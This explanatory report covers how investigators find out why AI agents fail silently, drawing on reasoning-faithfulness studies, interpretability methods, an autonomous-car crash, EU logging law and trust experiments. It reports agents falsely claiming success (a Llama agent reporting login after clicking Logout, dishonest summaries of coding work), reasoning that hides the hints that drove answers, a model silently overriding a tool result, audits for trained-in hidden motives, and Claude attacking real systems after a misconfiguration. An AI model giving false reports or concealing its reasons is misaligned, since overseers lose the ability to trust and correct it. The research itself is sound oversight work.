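The same developer had earlier found that in 34 of the 89 runs, the Llama agent logged in, clicked "Logout", and then reported a successful login. The developer first claimed that this was a general property of browser agents, then built two new tasks to reproduce it. Neither produced a false report in ten runs, and the developer withdrew the claim. The experiments are small and nobody else has repeated them, but they show the risk of generalising from one model and one task.

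Model developers now measure false reports too. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task. The website Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If that test resembles ordinary work, newer models' reports are much better evidence of what they did than older models' reports. But developers choose the tests for their own models, and a low average can hide tasks where false reports are common.

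An honest agent can also be mistaken. The agent in the revenue example could report in good faith that it had grouped customers by region. An investigator can use an agent's report as a lead, but should check it against the database, web page or bank account that the agent was supposed to change. An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, which is a separate problem.

### Records of the organisation

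A complete technical record can still leave out why a failure was possible. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) analysed 48 reports and other documents about the crash.

The timing of the system's actions is known almost to the tenth of a second. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, each time discarding the history it needed to predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed any action by a second. The system sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

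So much depended on the person in the driver's seat because of how Uber ran its tests, which a vehicle log would not record. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had no system for checking that operators were paying attention, and no dedicated safety manager for its tests. Staff who noticed a safety problem could not halt testing. Uber could also put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests.

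Macrae groups the sources of risk into five areas: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or could know) and cultural. Only one is mainly about the technology. The crash was obvious and led to a federal investigation that uncovered these facts. A run of wrong refunds would attract no such inquiry, so the company would need its own record of who set the agent's rules, who approved each change, and whose job it was to read the logs. In the personal-assistant incident where a fallback ran for five days, the log entry existed, but nobody read it.

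### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. An agent that orders drinks cans or grants ordinary refunds would normally fall outside these rules.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which events or data to log. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main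 elements of the decision.

These duties under the Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept its original date. But it relies on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so it may have little effect before December 2027.

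Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In one case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

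Suppose a credit-scoring system silently treats a missing income as zero. An Article 12 log might show only that the system scored the application without an error. If the log also stored the input, an investigator could find the zero, but would first need a reason to look. If someone discovered the fault after eight months, the company might already have lawfully deleted the earliest logs.

The right to an explanation could expose the fault sooner. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the result may realise that the company has the wrong figure. This works only when the error harms someone who then asks about it, because a customer who receives credit or a refund by mistake has little reason to ask.

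## Working out why a system did it

A complete trace can show exactly what an agent did without showing why. Suppose an agent sorts a company's invoices into accounting categories and gets one in 500 wrong. In one of these errors, it files a €240 bill for laptop bags from Harbour Travel Goods under "travel" instead of "equipment". The trace contains the invoice, the list of categories and the tool call that set the category, but no reason for the choice.

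The error could have several causes, each needing a different repair. The supplier's name or the delivery address, which is at an airport, may have misled the model. The agent may have just processed a batch of flight bookings. The model may also have learned a wrong association in training, in which case nothing in the invoice caused the error.

### Asking the model

If the investigator asks the agent why it chose "travel", it might answer that employees use laptop bags on business trips. That is plausible, but a model can write a plausible reason after the fact whatever the real cause was. Better evidence comes from chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer, because that text can influence the answer. Researchers usually don't know which factors produced an answer, so to test whether the reasoning is faithful they plant one:

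1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If 100 hints change 30 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning for 12 of them, the faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40%. *CRoS* (2026) also limits the test to questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

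In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length was not a sign of honesty. When further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

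Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Five of the six kinds of hint added text to the question, and these changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. The table shows five of the models. For the first column, AI judges decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. For the second, they did so with help from a keyword search. The last two columns use only a cruder keyword search.

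| Model | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The best result, 89.9%, is far above Anthropic's figures from 2025, but much of the difference may come from the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. The choice of judge also affects scores a great deal, as the two results for Qwen3.5-27B show.

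Acknowledgement also varied greatly with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those indicating that the model had given the same answer before. An invoice agent that can see how it filed a supplier's earlier bills is exposed to a hint much like the second kind. The last column of the table also implies that a company that stores only final answers may discard the only text in which the model mentioned the cause.

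*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions whether the test measures the right thing, arguing from tests on small models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The agent might write "bags for trips, so travel", and that step might really have led to the category, even though the supplier's name prompted it. But the missing factor is the one that matters to someone who has to prevent a repeat. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also justified answers without disclosing their biases when given ordinary, naturally worded questions with no planted hints.

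Evidence about the newest models is limited. Anthropic described the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, as a good reflection of its later behaviour, but reasoning can predict what a model will do without including the cause. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI test faithfulness in different ways and that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of results. The reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

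A model can also give a wrong account of how it reached a right answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in school. Internally, however, one pathway estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding emerged separately during training.

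### Changing the input

A counterfactual test, such as rerunning the refund agent's requests without the reviews, doesn't depend on the model's honesty. If the invoice agent repeatedly files the bags under "equipment" when the supplier is renamed Harbour Goods, the name affected its choice. The planted-hint test shows in the same way that a hint influenced an answer.

Such a test can also rule out an obvious cause. During training, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. One of these messages mentioned vodka. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne".

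Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. One common score, the Shapley value from game theory, is the average change in the output when a part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. The table gives invented probabilities that the agent chooses "travel" under two assumptions about how the model works.

| Clues on the invoice | Either clue is enough | Both clues are needed |
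|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Supplier's name only | 90% | 5% |
| Airport address only | 90% | 5% |
| Both | 95% | 95% |
| Shapley value of each clue | 45 points | 45 points |

When either clue is enough to cause the error, the supplier's name adds 85 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, an average of 45. When both clues are needed, it adds 0 or 90, which also averages 45. The score is the same in both cases, but changing the supplier's name fixes the error when both clues are needed and barely helps when either is enough. Deleting one clue at a time misleads in the opposite way, making both clues look harmless when either is enough, because each deletion lowers the probability by only 5 points.

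Testing every combination of clues would show how much each one contributed, but 20 clues have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample. Deleting a clue can also produce an unrealistic input. An invoice with no supplier may change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the original error, so it is safer to substitute several realistic names.

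A convincing explanation of what mattered in a decision may reveal little about the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, because of a statistical mistake, found "activity" that seemed to relate to emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that feature attribution and several methods for examining a model's internals can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. An investigator can check for this by running the same analysis on an untrained network. If the analysis highlights the supplier's name there too, the result is not evidence about what the trained model learned.

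Even a sound counterfactual result can show that the supplier's name changed the category without explaining why the model gave the name more weight than the words "laptop bags".

### Looking inside the model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers before it produces the next token. Researchers would like to read this computation directly, but a single artificial neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail, works around this in six steps:

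1. **Learn features.** Researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons with a larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.
2. **Build a stand-in for one prompt.** The features replace the neurons, and error terms fill in whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output matches exactly.
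3. **Measure the connections.** The direct effect of one feature on another is its activation times the weight of the connection. If a "travel in supplier's name" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "travel expense" feature, it contributes 1.2.
4. **Prune.** Software removes the weaker parts of the resulting graph, which typically shrinks it tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.
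5. **Group.** A person combines related features and traces the path from input to output.
6. **Intervene.** Researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. In the invoice case, the equivalent test would be to suppress the "travel" features that the supplier's name activates and see whether the agent then chooses "equipment".

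The method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it covered only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Without error terms, the largest stand-in for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved between parts of the text but not why. A graph of the invoice decision could therefore show the supplier's name feeding into "travel" without explaining why the model relied on the name.

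Each graph explains one output token. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand it, plus time for the interventions, and somebody must first pay to train the second network. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the grouping step with a language model in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. On questions like the one about Dallas, their system found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They then had it label 1,000 graphs and used another model to pick out those worth a person's time. This removes much of the labour, but the capitals task is simple and its intermediate step is known in advance.

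The second network may prove unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements to one image-recognition network made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and other researchers dispute it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Even if Cammarata is right, an investigator would still have to work out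 how thousands of readable neurons combined to put a bag under "travel".

### Putting internal states into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method in 2026 that produces sentences instead of graphs. One copy of the model describes an activation in writing, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

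The team used this method to examine a silent failure that could easily occur in an office. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. A trace would show both numbers, but not how the model came to ignore the tool. The written descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that. Circuit tracing supported this account, showing that the model drew on both numbers when it wrote its answer, but more strongly on its own result.

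The method also helped explain the Russian replies. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language. Changing the user's message would not have revealed that cause. People with access to the model's internals and, in the second case, its training data carried out both investigations before its release.

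The descriptions are often wrong in their details. In one test they quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can check such claims against the input, but not claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens, then confirm them with another method. They can also edit a description, convert it back into an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way worked about half the time.

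In a harder test, an AI auditor had to identify a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the new method and in under 3% without it. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed more than four times out of five. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to stated reasoning in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They put the model's layer-by-layer computation into words for each token and train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

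Developers have begun to investigate real incidents by examining models' internals. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks by Claude on real systems. In some of those incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. These were serious failures during security tests, so Anthropic had good reason to spend months on them, but a wrongly filed invoice will rarely get the same attention. A company that rents a closed model over the internet also can't inspect its activations, so it would have to ask the developer for help or use a model it can download.

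### Rare errors in long jobs

An error that affects one invoice in 500 is easier to investigate if it recurs each time the agent processes the same invoice. If the agent files the Harbour invoice under "travel" every time, a few dozen reruns with different changes may be enough to find the clue responsible. If the errors are random, nearly every rerun will come out right whatever the investigator changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves the error rate, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the investigator would need to run about 23,500 invoices with the change and another 23,500 without it.

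Collecting errors first greatly reduces the number of invoices the test needs. Suppose the company processes 10,000 invoices a month and finds all 20 errors. Fourteen involve suppliers with "travel" in their names, although only 300 of the 10,000 invoices do. The error rate in that group is 4.7%, compared with 0.06% elsewhere, and detecting a halving of the group's rate takes about 970 invoices for each version. Finding the 20 errors is difficult because occasional checks would miss most of them.

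Even unreliable reasoning can provide a lead when there are several errors to compare. If the model's reasoning mentions the real cause 35.5% of the time, the rate for the least acknowledged kind of hint, about seven of the 20 records should mention it. The investigator could search for phrases that the records share and test each one by changing the input. The test is essential because a false reason may recur just as often.

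Small influences are also hard to trace. A clue that raises the probability of "travel" from 48% to 52% can decide the category, but software may remove it from a circuit graph when pruning the weaker connections. An investigator can detect the clue's effect through reruns if they think to test it and repeat the test often enough.

Errors that develop over many steps are the hardest to explain. In a job of 30 steps, two earlier steps may each be enough to produce the wrong category, so correcting only one changes nothing, and there are 435 pairs to try. Circuit tracing would require a separate graph for each token of interest. The method that writes descriptions of activations produces about 500 tokens for each one, so reading a trace of 10,000 tokens would generate 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer traces impractical.

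Investigators therefore have to choose which moments to examine, and they can miss the important one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of 50 random tokens per response to check whether Claude suspected it was being tested. In one scenario, these samples revealed the suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning, because the suspicion appeared in only a small part of a long response.

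### Models a person can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when a decision has serious consequences, people should use models whose workings they can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points system, rather than try to explain opaque ones.

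An explanation of an opaque model is a simpler account of it. If that account matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original, so it must sometimes be wrong, and users can't easily tell when. This is especially serious for rare errors. The invoice agent makes mistakes in only 0.2% of cases, so an explanation that matched its choices 99% of the time could be wrong about every mistake.

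Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful fields, such as age or income. Rudin points to a few rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used for this purpose. A defendant could read and challenge those rules.

People who object that this gives up capability are often thinking of other kinds of task. In 2020 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton asked people to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. The example assumes that the opaque system is better, which Rudin disputes for structured data. The assumption is much easier to defend for tasks that involve free text, because a short list of rules isn't enough to read an arbitrary email or repair a program.

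For invoices, the choice between written rules and the agent depends on how much more accurate the agent is. If the rules get 97% right, they produce 300 errors a month where the agent produces 20, and being able to explain each error doesn't make up for the difference. But the company can combine methods. If 9,000 of the 10,000 invoices come from regular suppliers that always sell the same kind of goods, a plain table can assign their categories, and anyone can correct a wrong entry. The language model would handle only the other 1,000. If its errors were evenly spread, it would make two a month instead of 20, though invoices from unfamiliar suppliers are probably harder than average. Its remaining errors would be no easier to explain than before.

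## How errors and explanations change people's trust

While an error goes unnoticed, the system appears to work, and people's trust in it may even grow. Lee and See's example of the *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene as the ship drifted off course, fits this pattern. An error can lower trust only once someone discovers it, and how far trust falls depends on what they conclude from it.

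### A simple rule for gains and losses of trust

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how people's trust in an automated aid changes from one decision to the next. Seventy-five people studied 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

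| Person's first choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. The loss was greatest when people gave up a right answer because of the aid, and smaller when they ignored the bad advice and it did no harm.

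With these figures rounded, trust rises by 1.5 points after each action that appears right and falls by 4.5 points after each error the person notices. On average, trust rises as long as people notice errors in fewer than 1.5/(1.5 + 4.5), or 25%, of actions. If an agent gets 30% of its actions wrong and people notice every error, trust falls by an average of 0.3 points per action. If they notice only half the errors, trust rises by an average of 0.6 points per action.

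The next table applies the rule to ten actions, of which the third, sixth and eighth are wrong. Trust starts at 60.

| Point in the sequence | Trust if the person notices each error at once | Trust if the errors are silent |
|---|---|---|
| After action 2 | 63 | 63 |
| After action 3 (wrong) | 58.5 | 64.5 |
| After action 6 (wrong) | 57 | 69 |
| After action 8 (wrong) | 54 | 72 |
| After action 10 | 57 | 75 |
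| After discovery of all three errors | 57 | 57 |

When the person who saw nothing wrong discovers the three errors, they cancel three gains of 1.5 points and subtract three losses of 4.5. Their trust drops by 18 points at once, to the level it would have reached if they had seen the errors from the start, though the sudden drop may look like a collapse.

Another person might subtract the losses but keep the old gains and end at 61.5. Someone else may reason that the seven right actions looked no different from the three wrong ones, cancel those gains too, and end at 46.5. That is reasonable if they cannot check the seven actions.

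The rule is crude because its fixed steps would eventually push trust off the scale, whereas earlier work that Yang and colleagues describe found that an average person's trust levels off with experience. It also doesn't measure how much trust a system deserves. Although failures weighed more than successes, average trust at the end of the experiment was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, so people could tell better aids from worse ones. This was partly because they learned the outcome of every choice. The experiment contained no silent errors, so the last column of the table extends its results to a case that it didn't test.

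### Small errors in a simulated plant

The claim that even trivial errors damage trust is well known in this field and comes largely from *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996). In that study, people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could control a pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced their trust, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance.

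Operators used automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. If the same holds for agents, it supports one step in the loop described earlier, that more confidence leads to less checking.

When operators lost trust in one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less, but their trust in a separate component and in other systems did not fall. It is unclear what would count as a separate component in an agent. A company that catches its agent making bad refunds may see the agent's stock orders as the work of the same component, even if the two tasks have little in common.

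Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. The pump either obeyed exactly, ran 10% too fast or varied at random, and its display was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways. Combining these gave nine versions of the plant. Three students let the plant crash, so Lee analysed the other nine students.

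Random errors in the display significantly lowered average trust, from 83 to 75 out of 100, but errors in the pump itself had no significant overall effect. Trust again correlated modestly with use of the automatic controller (0.31). Lee didn't measure monitoring, so the study didn't test its link with trust.

*Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replication studies, lists Lee and others' 2021 replication of Muir and Moray's study as failed. The main disagreement between the two studies is over what trust depends on as it develops. Muir and Moray found that trust depended first on faith in the machine's future behaviour, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout. The "failed" label therefore doesn't settle whether small errors reduce trust.

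The pump errors may have shown no effect because the students didn't see them clearly. In interviews afterwards, nine of the 12 said they knew something was wrong but couldn't say how the pump errors differed from the display errors. Some couldn't identify the errors at all. Lee had also set the normal flow at 20 litres a second, while the original display seems to have shown 80, so a 10% error may have been 2 litres a second instead of 8. With only nine people, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. Together, the two studies provide limited evidence that small errors can reduce trust when operators recognise them.

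### Obvious mistakes and mistakes by algorithms

People react more strongly to some errors than to others of the same size. In two experiments on finding targets, an automated aid sometimes missed targets that people could easily spot themselves. People who saw these easy misses trusted the aid less, and disagreed with it more often on difficult cases, than people whose aid failed only on difficult ones. As a result, they performed worse overall. False alarms had much the same effect as misses.

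Silent failures can distort trust because people are most likely to notice errors on easy tasks. Suppose an agent wrongly files one laptop bag under "travel" and also misapplies a complicated tax rule to 40 invoices. A reviewer may notice the misfiled bag at once and never discover the tax errors. The reviewer's trust then depends on an unrepresentative sample of the agent's mistakes, so it could be too low for tasks the agent does well and too high for applying the tax rule.

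People may also lose more trust in a machine than in a person after an error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed people forecasts by a statistical algorithm, a human, both or neither. The participants then chose whether their payment would depend on the future forecasts of the algorithm or the human. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

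Later studies have not always found that people prefer human advice. A web page also titled *Algorithm aversion* summarises experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019) in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from other people. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for human answers.

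These results don't directly contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because people can be generally willing to take an algorithm's advice and still react harshly to its errors. An online experiment with repeated forecasts challenges the Dietvorst findings more directly. It compared how people used advice after errors by an algorithm and by a human. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, algorithm aversion didn't increase immediately after bad advice. People therefore judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than a human's in some settings, but not in all.

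A sense of control also seems to help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same three researchers, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A company could apply this by letting staff change an agent's decisions, though they won't necessarily change the right ones.

### When a system improves or fails again

Trust doesn't always rise when a system becomes more reliable. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The mix was 51 to 49, and the image disappeared after 1.2 seconds, so an accurate recommendation from an aid was useful. Each person did this 300 times.

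In an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, 53 people used an aid that improved from 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 100%, while another 45 used one that deteriorated from 100% to 50%. Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time, and their trust rose as it improved. The researchers conclude that trust has difficulty recovering after a very unreliable start, and that developers should wait until a system is reasonably reliable before giving it to users.

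Nobody told the participants whether they or the aid had been right, so this experiment comes closer to silent failure than the one by Yang and colleagues. Another possible explanation for the result is that, without feedback, people may not have noticed the aid getting better. Rittenberg and colleagues consider this less likely because trust did respond when the aid got worse. Yet in the first 50 trials, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than others trusted the coin toss. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests people had trouble judging accuracy without feedback.

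People whose aid improved became more accurate even as they reported trusting it less. This suggests that they still followed at least some of its advice, though the experiment didn't record reliance directly. A company that surveyed its staff about an improving agent could find falling trust and wrongly conclude that they had stopped using its output.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied repeated failures. Fifty-four people each solved six puzzles with a robot, taking turns to place pieces on a printed outline. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it held a piece. Some participants saw the same failure three times, and others saw each kind once.

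Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no failure, to 5.69 after the first failure. Neither the number nor the variety of later failures had a significant effect on trust, although participants rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure differed from its first. They considered freezing less severe than the other two types of failure.

Tabatabaei and colleagues found that trust after a failure depended on how severe that failure was and how severe the previous one had been. They conclude that a severe failure reduces trust more when it follows a mild one, because the mild failure leads people to expect only small problems. That conclusion requires the two effects to interact, but the test for an interaction was not significant (p = 0.19). The data fit a simpler account in which any failure leaves trust lower if the one before it was mild.

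### Explaining why a system might fail

Explaining why a system might make errors can preserve people's trust in it after they see it make them. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

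Such an explanation can improve or worsen a person's decisions, depending on how accurate the aid is. Suppose a person gets 60% of decisions right without help and follows the aid's advice in 70% of cases, regardless of whether the advice is right. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the person gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60%, or 74%, of decisions right. If an explanation persuades them to follow it in 80% of cases, their accuracy rises to 76%. But with an aid that is right only half the time, the same explanation reduces their accuracy from 53% to 52%. A person who can't see the aid's errors can't tell which kind of aid they have.

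The content of an explanation also affects trust. In automated driving experiments reviewed by Lee, Victor and colleagues found that a detailed description of the system, given in advance, led drivers to trust it too much, while Hergeth and colleagues found that drivers told in advance about the system's limits trusted it less at first than drivers who weren't. For an agent that hides its errors, a warning about particular limits may be more useful than a general account of how it works, because the warning lowers trust in the cases where trust should be lower.

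Research on explainable AI, which tries to show users why a model gave an output, has had similarly mixed results. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The correlation doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. A more useful test is whether explanations help people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

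Explanations sometimes fail to help people recognise when an AI is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Similarly, in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues described earlier, people with a more informative display of an agent's work were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

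Explanations can also reduce the acceptance of wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations helped when they made wrong answers much easier to detect. People who would have to redo nearly all the work to check an answer had little reason to use the explanation.

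This distinction explains much of the disagreement. In the invoice example, the statement "employees take laptop bags on business trips" makes the category "travel" sound reasonable but gives the reader nothing to check, so it may increase trust in a wrong decision. An explanation that quotes the line on the invoice and the company's definition of "travel" may prevent that trust, because it lets the reader see the mismatch. Even when an explanation can be checked, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision.

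### Apologies and explanations after a failure

A system or its operator can also try to repair trust after an error comes to light. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested this in a computer game in which 38 people fought fires with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds. It told half the players only that it was busy, and explained to the rest that it first had to help someone leave the building. The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points.

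| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| An explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

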